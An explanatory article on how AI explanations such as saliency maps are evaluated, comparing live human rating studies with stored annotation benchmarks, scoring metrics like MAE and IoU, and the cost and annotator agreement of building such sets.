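# Human Judgement and Automated Benchmarks in the Evaluation of AI Explanations: Reproducibility and Cost

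## What does it mean to evaluate an AI explanation, and who can be the judge?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produces its outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, whose calculations involve too many numbers for anyone to find the reason for an output by reading them, so researchers build separate methods that produce explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some part of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that humans can understand.

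That definition leaves open what makes one explanation better than another, and researchers haven't agreed on an answer. They can check a classifier's output against correct labels, but they rarely have correct explanations to compare with, because nobody knows in advance why the model did what it did. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that one in three offered no evidence beyond a few examples that looked sensible.

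Researchers who want better evidence need a judge. They can run a live rating study, in which they recruit people to rate the explanations or use them in a task. They can compare the explanations with a stored annotation set, which contains marks or labels that people made earlier on a fixed collection of inputs. Or they can use an automated score, which a program or language model computes with no new human judgement.

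### Three kinds of explanation

A saliency map gives each pixel or word of an input a number for its importance to the model's output. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the input as a list of values x₁ to x_d and the map as a matching list of scores a₁ to a_d. People usually view the map for an image as a heatmap. One of the simplest methods sets each score aᵢ to the size of the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the model's output f, such as its confidence in "cat", changes when pixel i changes slightly.

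In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) gave an image classifier a photograph of a cat and applied LIME, a method that hides patches of the image and records how the output changes. LIME highlighted some patches on the cat and two outside it. We cannot tell from the picture alone whether LIME made a mistake or the classifier was relying on the background.

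A written explanation is a statement in ordinary language. For example, a model might label a film review as negative and add the note "the reviewer found the plot tedious". Chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before an answer, is also a written explanation.

A feature description explains a part inside the model instead of a single output. If a neuron in a language model activates strongly on words like "Danube", "Mekong" and "Thames" and hardly at all on others, its feature description would be "names of rivers". Researchers also describe features they extract with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break the model's internal activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once.

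Saliency maps are no longer the main subject of explainability research. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences and found that 18% were mainly about saliency maps and similar scores and 31% about concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders. However, of the 34 researchers and practitioners who answered their questionnaire about a recent project, 71% had used saliency maps or similar scores.

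### Real users, lay people, or nobody

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed the standard way to sort evaluations, into three levels, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They thought that too much of the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it". *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still lists the same three levels.

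Application-grounded evaluation, the top level, tests explanations with real users on real tasks. If a method is supposed to help doctors, doctors diagnose patients with it, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other humans help with the same task. This is the most direct evidence available and the hardest to get, because it takes experts' time.

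Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Participants might pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the counterfactual version, they say what would have to change in the input to change the model's prediction. These experiments are cheaper and suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under time pressure.

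Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It computes a proxy for explanation quality, such as the number of rules in a rule list. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mostly for kinds of model that human experiments have already validated, but they also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. The earlier validation matters because a short rule list counts as a good explanation only if someone has shown that people understand short rule lists better.

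A live rating study belongs to one of the two levels that involve people, depending on who takes part and what they do. Automated scores belong to the level without people, and so do ratings from a language model, even if they read like a person's.

Stored annotations are hard to classify as either human judgement or an automated benchmark, because people make them but a program compares them with explanations. Mohseni and Ragan distinguish two ways of collecting human judgements. In the first, participants review existing explanations. This allows a direct comparison between methods, but it ties the result to the explanations shown, and seeing an explanation may bias the reviewer. In the second, participants see only the input and its label, and mark the parts that matter, such as the region of a photograph that shows a cat or the words that make an article medical. These marks do not depend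 on any particular explanation, so a program can compare them with the output of methods invented later.

So human judgement goes into the score, but people judge only the photographs and articles, and no one looks at the explanation being tested. Mohseni and Ragan call their benchmark human-grounded, while Nauta and colleagues class the same kind of comparison as functional evaluation, which involves no users. Each label is partly right, since the data come from people doing a simplified task (non-experts for the photographs, engineers and physicians for the articles) and the scoring is arithmetic. When a stored set of marks is used, however, it serves as a proxy, and the condition that Doshi-Velez and Kim set for proxies ought to apply: someone should first show that agreement with the marks goes together with whatever the explanation is meant to achieve.

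### Plausible and faithful

A person evaluating an explanation can mostly judge its plausibility, which is how well it matches what people find reasonable. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that this is dangerous. In their example, a court judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

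An explanation that looks right to people may not describe the model correctly. In a well-known example, a classifier separates wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. A saliency map that highlights the snow describes this bad classifier correctly, but it looks wrong and scores badly against an outline of the animal. A map that highlights the animal's face would please most raters but mislead them. Wang and colleagues point out that this can happen in practice, because some methods partly redraw the input image whatever the model was doing, and so highlight the husky.

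Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should involve no human judgement of explanation quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-provided labels, since these express what the model should have done. If they are right, live ratings and stored annotations both measure plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg also distrust task performance as a measure of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model decided. Forward simulation partly avoids this objection because participants have to predict the model's own output, and Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the existing approaches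 to evaluating faithfulness. They object to relying on people's opinions of explanations, but people can still play a useful part in the evaluation.

Automated scores are the usual alternative. For instance, researchers delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how far the model's output falls. These scores are not conclusive either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so each test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

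### The same number again, or the right number

Advocates of stored annotations call them reproducible, but the term has conflicting definitions. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that different disciplines use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses. It reserved "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting them from new data. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computer science, had adopted nearly the reverse in 2016. To avoid confusion, "recomputation" here means obtaining a score again from the same stored data, and "replication" means collecting the human data again from new people and comparing the results.

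Scores from a stored annotation set are almost guaranteed to be recomputable, because the same marks, saliency map and formula will give the same number. Recomputing a score does not show whether ten new annotators would mark the same pixels, which is a question of replication. Scores from live rating studies can also be recomputed if the researchers publish the individual ratings, so it is unfair to credit a stored set with recomputation and then fault live ratings for failing at replication. The main difference is that a new explanation can be scored against a stored set without new people, whereas a rating study needs people to rate it.

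A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same number, and valid if it measures the right thing. The National Academies committee uses an archery target to explain the closely related terms precision and accuracy. Three arrows close together in the outer ring are precise but inaccurate. The committee also warns that if nobody knows where the bull's eye is, a tight cluster may only show a consistent bias, and this warning fits explanations well. Recomputing a stored score amounts to measuring the same arrow twice, so it is even weaker evidence than a tight cluster.

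Human raters can agree with one another and still be wrong, even when there are many of them. Wang and colleagues give the example of people who know little about dogs rating explanations for the label "bullmastiff". They may prefer a map that covers the general shape of a dog to one that highlights what distinguishes the breed.

Automated scores also have a validity problem. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct for an artificial classification task where they knew the true answer. They then tested how well 200 people understood the classifier. Some of the differences in correctness did not affect understanding. A method can therefore improve its correctness score without helping its users, at least for explanations that resemble saliency maps.

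### How often researchers ask people

Papers on explainable AI rarely test their explanations with humans, though the most striking figure overstates how rare this is. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian for three months to search Scopus, a large database of research papers and preprints. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A second search kept only the 253 that also mentioned testing with humans, and three people scored each of these by hand. Sixteen were off topic, 109 contained no human evaluation and 128 contained one. Those 128 are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

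The finding depends on the second search, because the team counted the other 18,001 papers as having no human test without reading them. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper that describes its human experiment only in the main text. It required a word such as "human" or "user" followed almost immediately by one from a short list: experiment, test, trial, evaluation, validation, feedback, interview. The list doesn't include "study" or "participants", so an abstract that reports "a user study with 40 participants" would fail the filter unless it used an accepted phrase elsewhere. The team also left out review articles, workshop papers and anything not in English.

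Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the figure only to 7%. Other counts suggest that the error could be larger. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in one in five of their 312 papers, or about 60. Moshkovitz and colleagues found them in 11% of 617 papers, or nearly 70, and in 19 to 20% of papers in smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference in 2025. (They used a language model to extract each paper's claims, and a human check agreed with 22 of 25 of its answers.) The two main samples come from different years, so they don't overlap. Together they contain roughly 130 papers with user studies, about as many as Suh and colleagues found in all of Scopus.

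These surveys cover leading conferences, and the many lesser-known papers in Scopus may well test with people less often. Still, 0.7% is best read as a minimum, and between a tenth and a fifth is a better estimate for papers at the main conferences. That is low for a field whose stated aim is human understanding. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of the papers they surveyed claimed to test faithfulness, about five times as many as claimed a user study.

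Existing human tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers in the Scopus count, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some others relied on two or three experts. In many of the 128 papers, participants only answered a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable.

Suh and colleagues also coded a paper as zero if its only human involvement was a comparison of its explanations with stored human annotations. They did not count this comparison as human evaluation.

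The opposite view is appealing because live studies take time and money, and often need an ethics board's approval. Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that the expense and delay deter machine learning researchers. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, offer a stored set of human marks on images and texts as a "reproducible and cost-efficient" alternative to repeated ratings. They claim that researchers can collect human judgement once and reuse it to evaluate every new explanation.

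## How does a stored set of human annotations score an explanation?

Mohseni and colleagues' benchmark contains 1,500 items: 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet, both standard image collections, plus 200 film reviews and 200 newsgroup posts. People draw on each photograph, the researchers combine the drawings into a mask, and a program compares the mask with the saliency map. The researchers' choices at each step affect which explanations score well.

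### From ten drawings to one mask

Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, annotated each item. For each photograph, they were given the name of an object in it and drew loops around the areas that "explain" the object. For each text, they selected words and phrases, such as those that make a film review positive. Each batch began with the same two items, so that workers could get used to the task and the researchers could check that the workers were paying attention.

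The researchers then laid the ten drawings on top of one another to make a graded human-attention mask, in which each pixel's value, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of workers who circled it. If all ten circled a cat's face and two circled its tail, the face pixels get 1 and the tail pixels get 0.2. The older alternative, a single-layer (or outline) mask, gives 1 to every pixel of the object and 0 to everything else. It counts the tail as much as the face, even though the workers tended to pick out the faces of living things.

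The value 0.2 means that two people in ten included the tail. The workers only drew loops, without rating importance, so 0.2 does not mean that anyone considered the tail one fifth as important as the face. A saliency map, however, gives each pixel a degree of importance, and it gets a perfect score only if that degree equals the share of people who circled the pixel. It isn't obvious why a good explanation would match those shares.

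Two of the researchers clipped the image masks before storing them, tracing the exact outline of each object and setting every pixel outside it to 0. They did this because people draw imprecisely, and a loop around a cat's head usually includes some of the sofa.

However, clipping also deletes background that workers included on purpose. If all ten workers had circled the rails under a train because rails help people recognise trains, the stored mask would still be 0 there. If a classifier relied on the rails, as the husky classifier relied on snow, an accurate saliency map would lose points for every rail pixel it highlighted.

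Clipping the image annotations therefore rules out background as part of a good explanation before any scoring begins. The researchers did not filter the text annotations this way. Later users cannot easily revisit the decision to clip, because the public repository that Mohseni, Block and Ragan describe in *ML Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark* lists the combined masks and the outlines but not the ten separate drawings.

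### From mask to score

The program puts the saliency map and the mask on the same scale from 0 to 1, takes the gap between them at each pixel, and averages the gaps over the whole image. This average is the mean absolute error (MAE). The score is 1 minus the error. For an image of n pixels, with saliency values sᵢ and mask values mᵢ:

score = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |sᵢ − mᵢ|

Take an image with only four pixels, which show a cat's face, its chest, its tail and the sofa.

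| | Face | Chest | Tail | Sofa | Mean gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | | |
| Human-attention mask | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | | |
| Gap | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.775 |
| Outline mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Gap | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.725 |

The same map scores 0.775 against the human-attention mask and 0.725 against the outline. The difference comes entirely from the chest, where the map's value is closer to the mask's 0.8 than to the outline's 1. At the tail, the map is off by 0.4 in both comparisons, giving too much weight compared with the human-attention mask and too little compared with the outline.

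Intersection over union (IoU) is the more familiar way to compare a map with an object. It divides the number of pixels in both the highlighted area and the object by the number in at least one of them. A researcher must first decide which pixels count as highlighted, and the score can depend heavily on that decision. With a cut-off of 0.5, the example map highlights the face and the tail, and its IoU with the outline is 2/3. With a cut-off of 0.3, it also highlights the chest, and the IoU rises to 1. With a cut-off of 0.7, it highlights only the face, and the IoU falls to 1/3.

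This has misled researchers in practice. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, examined programs that learn to locate objects from image labels alone. They found that studies of these programs often used a fixed cut-off, usually 0.2, although the best value varied widely between datasets and models. A method that merely spread its scores more evenly could appear to improve. When they chose cut-offs fairly and gave every method the same amount of labelled data for tuning, none of five later methods beat, on average, the 2016 method that all of them had set out to improve. (The cut-off was one cause among several. The original papers had also used different amounts of labelled data.)

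Mohseni and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to prefer MAE, which needs no cut-off and keeps the fine detail in the map. But unlike IoU, MAE averages over every pixel, including background that the map correctly left blank. Pang and Zhao (2026) explain in *From Formulas to Protocols* that a prediction can therefore miss a small object and still score well.

For instance, suppose a cat fills 5 pixels of a 100-pixel image. One saliency map puts all its weight on a single background pixel. It gets that pixel and the 5 cat pixels wrong, so it scores 0.94 against the outline. Another map covers the whole cat but also 10 pixels around it, and scores 0.90, which is lower than the map that missed the cat. Under IoU, the first map scores 0 and the second scores 0.33.

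This also contradicts the benchmark paper's statement that a map with no overlap with the mask has an error of 1.0. The error is 1.0 only if the map and the mask together fill the whole image at full strength, and in the example it is 0.06. *Towards Size-invariant Salient Object Detection* (2025) shows a related problem in images with several objects, where larger objects count for more.

MAE needs no cut-off, but its score also depends on how we choose to scale the map. If we square every value in the four-pixel map, it becomes (0.81, 0.16, 0.36, 0). The pixels keep their order of importance, but the score against the outline drops from 0.725 to 0.58.

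Some measures avoid both choices. Choe and colleagues use pixel average precision, which lowers the cut-off step by step and records how much of the highlighted area lies on the object and how much of the object is highlighted. The four-pixel map scores a perfect 1 on this measure, squared or not, because it ranks all three cat pixels above the sofa. The measure does evaluate maps pixel by pixel, although Mohseni and colleagues write that Choe and colleagues do not. Its drawback for Mohseni and colleagues is that it needs a mask of ones and zeros, which would discard the grading that ten annotators provided.

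### Two earlier stored sets

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) introduced an earlier set of stored human annotations, VQA-HAT, to compare with models that answer questions about photographs. The researchers showed people a blurred photograph and a question, such as how many players are visible, and asked them to sharpen the parts needed to answer it. About 800 workers produced maps of these parts for nearly 60,000 image-question pairs.

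They also tested the marks by showing the partly sharpened images to other people and asking them the questions. In the best of three versions of the task, where the annotators already knew the answer, the second group answered 78.7% of questions correctly, almost as many as people who saw the original photographs (80.0%). The marks therefore covered nearly everything a person needed to answer. They could still cover too much, because people add noise when they sharpen irrelevant areas, as *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) points out.

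Das and colleagues scored a model by shrinking its map and the human map to a 14 × 14 grid, ranking the cells of each by importance, and computing the correlation between the rankings. They used rankings because changing one setting in the model can make its map look more peaked or more diffuse. The best model's correlation with the human maps was 0.264, compared with 0.623 between two people's maps.

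Das and colleagues made an artificial map that was brightest in the middle and identical for every image. It correlated with the human maps at 0.458, better than the model did. People tend to ask about whatever is in the centre of a photograph, so a map can match human marks fairly well without containing any information about the model or even the image. Choe and colleagues ran a similar check, and on one dataset a central blob scored 46.7, compared with 60.5 for the best method. Mohseni and colleagues do not report how a central blob would score on their benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether a score of 0.7, for example, is impressive.

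For text, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets in which people marked the snippets that support a label. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking factual claims and reading reports of clinical trials. If a method selects whole snippets, ERASER counts a snippet as correct when its IoU with a human-marked one, measured in words or parts of words, is above 0.5. If a method gives every word a number, ERASER scores it across all cut-offs, much as pixel average precision does.

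DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with people separately from faithfulness. To measure faithfulness, they deleted the selected words, or kept only those words, and recorded how the model's confidence changed. The two measures could favour different methods. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that control how much each word contributes to the next step. On film reviews, they matched the human marks better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280), but deleting the words that LIME ranked highest reduced the model's confidence more (0.187 against 0.129).

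DeYoung and colleagues also found that stored annotations can be incomplete. In several of the datasets, the original annotators had marked only enough text to justify the label. An explanation that picked out a different but equally relevant sentence would have lost points. The researchers therefore paid for new annotations of all the supporting evidence in parts of the test data.

### Comparing the masks with live ratings

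A stored mask that replaces live ratings should give similar results. Mohseni and colleagues tested this on 100 photographs of cats and dogs, two of the 20 classes in their PASCAL VOC set. They used one classifier, VGG-19, and one main explanation method, Grad-CAM, which produces smooth, blurry heatmaps. They did not run the comparison on text.

The researchers recruited 200 crowdworkers, who each rated 14 heatmaps from 1 to 10 for "how good" the AI was at explaining the cat or dog. Each person's first four ratings were for practice, which leaves 2,000 ratings, or about 20 per image. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating to adjust for people who are generous or harsh in general.

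The scores from the human-attention mask and the outline mask correlated at 0.896, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Much of this agreement follows from how the masks were made. After clipping, both are 0 outside the animal and can differ only within it, so every background pixel adds the same error to both scores.

The live ratings correlated at 0.428 with scores from the human-attention mask and at 0.268 with scores from the outline. The two masks therefore account for about 18% and 7% of the variation in ratings (the squares of the correlations).

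The p-values for these two correlations cannot both be right. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong by chance if there were no real relationship. On the same 100 images, a stronger correlation must have a smaller p-value, but the paper gives 0.002 for the stronger one and less than 0.001 for the weaker. The 0.268 correlation is also the intercept of the outline mask's regression line, so it may be a copying error. The correct figure may be 0.313, the slope of that line, because the slope and the correlation are identical in the other two comparisons. With either figure, the human-attention mask follows the ratings more closely than the outline does.

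That is the paper's best evidence for collecting ten drawings instead of tracing one outline. It fits the researchers' explanation that people care more about some parts of an animal, especially the face, and rate a heatmap higher when it covers those parts.

The paper's second argument is weaker. The researchers drew regression lines between the different sets of scores and tested whether the lines had a slope of 1 and passed through zero. Because the lines did not, they concluded that the human-attention mask contains additional information and that ratings differ significantly from both masks. But two measures can differ without either being more informative, and there is no reason to expect a heatmap that people rate 7 out of 10 to have an average pixel error of exactly 0.3.

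### Biased raters or an incomplete mask?

The ratings and masks differ considerably, with a correlation of 0.428. Mohseni and colleagues attribute part of the difference to two biases in the raters.

A heatmap's appearance may affect how people rate it. The researchers ran another rating study with LIME heatmaps for the same images and classifier. LIME works on patches of the image, so its heatmaps look blockier than Grad-CAM's. People gave them lower ratings, and the relationship between ratings and mask scores differed between the two methods. The researchers took this as a sign that people were responding to how the heatmaps looked. However, LIME and Grad-CAM also highlight different pixels, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of a heatmap's appearance from the effect of its content.

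Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, separated the effect of the display from that of the underlying map. They displayed each Grad-CAM map as a heatmap, as contour lines or as a plain mask with no shading. Ninety participants, 30 for each style, saw nine versions of a map at a time with different display settings, and selected those that captured the object well. As the overlap between map and object grew, the number of versions people accepted rose almost twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for plain masks. So the display changes people's judgements even when the underlying map is the same.

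This is less clearly a bias. Heatmaps and contours show which areas matter most, and the participants seem to have used this to disregard faint colouring around the object. A plain mask does not show that information. If users will see a heatmap in practice, they also have to understand its appearance, but a score based on a stored mask cannot account for appearance because the program compares only the numbers.

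The other reported bias is that raters penalized heatmaps more for missing parts of the animal than for highlighting background. Mohseni and colleagues split the images by which of these errors was more common in the heatmap. Ratings were more closely tied to the error in images with mostly missed parts (a slope of −0.306) than in those with mostly highlighted background (−0.121).

Zhao and colleagues found the same preference with a different task. Their participants accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map covered too much and 2.41 when it covered too little, even though they had been told that a good map should be largely limited to the object. Two studies with different participants and questions have therefore found that people tolerate extra background, at least for Grad-CAM maps.

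This could mean that raters are careless about background, or that the mask should not count all background as error. Raters may think some context belongs in an explanation, or they may know that a blurry heatmap always spills over the edge of a small animal and ignore the spill. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these possibilities because clipping removed any background the annotators had marked. If the unclipped drawings predicted the ratings better than the clipped ones, that would suggest the mask was incomplete.

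Mohseni and colleagues also noticed that no heatmap was rated below 3, although several scored under 0.3 against both masks. Those heatmaps highlighted only one animal in photographs with more than one cat or dog. The researchers suggest that the raters were not paying enough attention. But a classifier needs only one cat to label a photograph as "cat", and the raters had been told that the heatmap showed which parts the AI used for its decision. A heatmap of one cat could therefore be a complete explanation, in which case the raters were right to be lenient.

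Some of the gap may come from MAE itself, which depends on how much of the image the object fills. A heatmap can score well because the cat is small, and no rater would give extra marks for that. Averages of about 20 ratings also contain some noise, which would lower the correlation even if the mask were perfect.

The evidence supports only the claim that people judge heatmaps differently depending on the display and the type of error, and that the masks do not capture those differences. Calling this a bias would require an independent way of knowing which heatmaps were good. Mohseni and colleagues use the mask for this, but they also set out to test whether the mask is a good standard. A better check would use a classifier whose reasons the researchers know because they planted them, as Baer and colleagues did in their artificial task.

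### The case for reuse

The argument for reuse holds even if the raters are unbiased. Ratings apply only to the explanations that people saw, whereas stored annotations can also score later ones. Mohseni and colleagues argue that this matters because a team usually goes through many rounds of training and testing. The team could pay for annotations once and then score every new version at almost no cost.

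They add that someone who has rated one set of heatmaps brings that experience to the next, so a team that wants fresh judgements has to find new participants each time. In the 2018 version of the benchmark, Mohseni and Ragan had already used stored annotations on a small scale. They scored LIME on 100 images against areas that ten people had marked with a tablet and stylus. Of the pixels LIME highlighted, 39% were inside the marked areas, and LIME highlighted 58% of the pixels in those areas. Anyone with the same annotations could calculate these percentages for another method.

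The repository describes this kind of evaluation as "fast, replicable, and objective". It is fast, and the scores can be recomputed, but nobody in the published experiments tested replication by asking ten new people to annotate the same images. The arithmetic is objective because it gives the same answer whoever runs it, but the loops that people drew are not objective.

Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark tests only the plausibility of a saliency map, not its faithfulness. They assume that the map already describes the model correctly. This is a large assumption for a team developing a new explanation method, since faithfulness is usually what the team most needs to establish. Mohseni and colleagues also warn that marks and ratings from crowdworkers may not carry over to other tasks or to expert users. For example, a radiologist might circle very different parts of a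 scan than a layperson would.

Their claim about cost is more cautious than the phrase "cost-efficient" suggests. They acknowledge that collecting ten drawings per item takes a lot of time, and say that the benchmark can "potentially" reduce costs over repeated design cycles. They paid $0.40 for a batch of annotations and $0.20 for a batch of ratings, but did not calculate how many rounds of ratings a stored set would have to replace to save money.

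## What does a stored set cost, and how many annotators does it need?

If collecting a stored annotation set costs F and one round of live ratings costs L, the stored set becomes cheaper than live ratings after F/L rounds. The pay rates Mohseni and colleagues reported are enough to calculate this number for their benchmark.

### The break-even point

Each annotation task paid $0.40 and produced ten usable drawings, since two of its 12 items were for practice. One hundred images with ten annotators each need 1,000 drawings, or 100 tasks, which cost $40. The live study also cost $40 for the same number of images, with 200 raters each doing one task at $0.20. F/L is therefore 1, so the stored set costs as much as one round of ratings, and every later round it replaces saves $40.

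The number of live rounds a stored set must replace to recover its cost depends on how many ratings each round collects. A usable drawing cost $0.04 and a usable rating $0.02, but the live study gathered about 20 ratings per image, while the stored set has only ten drawings per image. With ten ratings per image, a live round would cost $20 and the set would have to replace two rounds. Methods that get the same precision from fewer ratings, such as importance sampling and Bayesian aggregation, increase the number of rounds further. But a team that compares five explanation methods needs ratings for all five, so one comparison counts as five rounds.

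The whole benchmark of 1,500 items costs $600 in wages, as much as 15 rounds of live ratings at $40, but each of those rounds covers only 100 images. Live ratings for all 1,500 items would also cost $600 a round, so the stored set would again break even after one round. A team that only works on cats and dogs has little use for the other 1,400 items and would do better to annotate its own 100 images. A team that can download a suitable set pays nothing for it, and the rounds that the set replaces can be spread across all its users.

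These sums count only wages, and the wages for text look too low. Mohseni and colleagues chose $0.40 per task to reach an average of $10 an hour, which allows 2.4 minutes per task, or 12 seconds per item. That is long enough to circle a cat in an image, but most adults need about 50 seconds to read a 200-word film review. Twelve such reviews would take ten minutes, so a task should pay about $1.67 at $10 an hour. The benchmark's 400 texts would then cost around $670 instead of $160. Either the text annotators skimmed or many of them earned far less than $10 an hour.

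### Costs beyond wages

Platform fees raise both bills equally. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* page, Amazon charged 20% on top of workers' pay, and another 20% for tasks done by ten or more people. The higher fee probably applied to both studies, which would raise each $40 to $56 and leave the break-even point unchanged.

The same goes for fairer wages, if annotators and raters both get them. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes relying on the platform as a full-time job, and writes that the work was typically underpaid and that only a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines. Prices from older studies are therefore a poor guide to what a team should budget today. They are also out of date because Amazon closed the platform on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *FAQs*), so anyone repeating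 either study has to recruit elsewhere.

Researchers' time is harder to price. Mohseni and colleagues built interfaces for drawing on images, selecting words and rating heatmaps, and an ethics board approved the information sheet that annotators read. A live study also needs an interface and ethics approval, but a team can usually reuse them in later rounds. If S is the cost of this one-off work for the live study, and F includes the cost of all the one-off work for the stored set, the break-even point becomes (F − S)/L. If preparation costs about the same for both, those costs cancel out.

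Only the stored set needs traced outlines, so the cost of tracing them does not cancel out. Two of the researchers traced them for 1,100 photographs. If each outline took three minutes, the work took 55 hours. Even at the crowdworkers' rate of $10 an hour, that time would be worth $550, almost as much as all the crowdworkers' wages together. The set would then cost $1,150 and would have to replace about two full rounds of $600 to break even.

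Expert judgements are more expensive, whether the experts are marking scans or rating explanations. The number of rounds needed to break even stays about the same if both jobs take experts equally long, but each round avoided saves much more money. The case for reuse is therefore strongest in fields like radiology, where few teams can afford even one large annotation effort.

Some teams avoid paying for new marks. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) call the human effort of annotating explanations "prohibitive". For some of the benchmark's eight image datasets, they reused marks that professionals had already made, such as radiologists' outlines on lung scans and security inspectors' labels on baggage X-rays. For pets, human actions and everyday objects, they separated the object from its background and used the result as a proxy for human marks. This is cheap, but it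 produces an outline, and in the cat and dog study outlines predicted people's ratings less well than ten combined drawings did.

Another way to save money is to have a model write the annotations and a person correct them. Hooshanfar, Kazerouni and colleagues (2026) did this in *OpenVAM* to get written explanations of why certain parts of an image attract people's gaze, which they describe as "costly to collect and inherently ambiguous". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the explanations, and one expert checked that each object was visible and in the right place, and corrected the failures. That check does not establish whether the explanation is right, which is the ambiguous part.

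### How far annotators agree

A set needs more annotators when people disagree more. Raw percentage agreement is a poor measure of this, because people who mark only a few words will agree on most of the others by chance. Krippendorff's alpha (α) corrects for it:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that α also handles missing entries and more than two annotators, which is useful for crowdsourced data.

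Suppose two people mark the important words in a ten-word review. One marks words 1, 2 and 3, and the other marks words 1, 2 and 4. They disagree on two words out of ten, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two of their 20 decisions, drawn at random without replacement, differ. Six decisions are "marked" and 14 are "unmarked", so this probability is 2 × (6/20) × (14/19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.442, or 0.55, although the two people agreed on 80% of the words.

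The correction is severe when marks are rare. If two people each mark a different word in a 100-word review, they agree on 98% of the words, but α is about −0.005. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters looked for places where a chatbot explicitly referred to a relationship with the user. They agreed 95.57% of the time, but α was only 0.101.

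Agreement between annotators varies widely in recent datasets. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports it for two collections of social media posts, HateXplain in English and HateBRXplain in Portuguese, in which annotators labelled each post and marked the words that justified the label. For *Learning to Explain* (2026), two people checked words that a language model had marked as evidence. For the other two sources in the table, people rated written material. *MedTutor* (2026) covers a system that produces medical teaching material, and *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) includes written justifications for fact-checks.

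| Data | What people judged | People per item | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Label | 3 | 0.42 |
| HateXplain | Marked words | 3 | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain | Label | 2 experts | 0.75 |
| HateBRXplain | Marked words | 2 experts | 0.62 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | Words marked by a model | 2 | 0.84 |
| CoLA (grammar) | Words marked by a model | 2 | 0.64 |
| MedTutor | Quality of teaching material | 2 radiologists | 0.048 to 0.661 |
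| Fact-checks | Quality of evidence and justifications | 2 | −0.043 to 0.419 |

The highest figure, 0.84, comes from the easiest job. Film reviews contain obvious words like "excellent", and two people who check the same draft will probably agree more than two people who start from a blank page. When people marked words independently, α was 0.49 and 0.62. Muscato and colleagues also measured how much two annotators' marks overlap, as the number of words that both marked divided by the number that either marked. The overlap was 0.35 in one dataset and 0.67 in the other. (The paper prints the same name for both, but the lower figure presumably belongs to HateXplain.)

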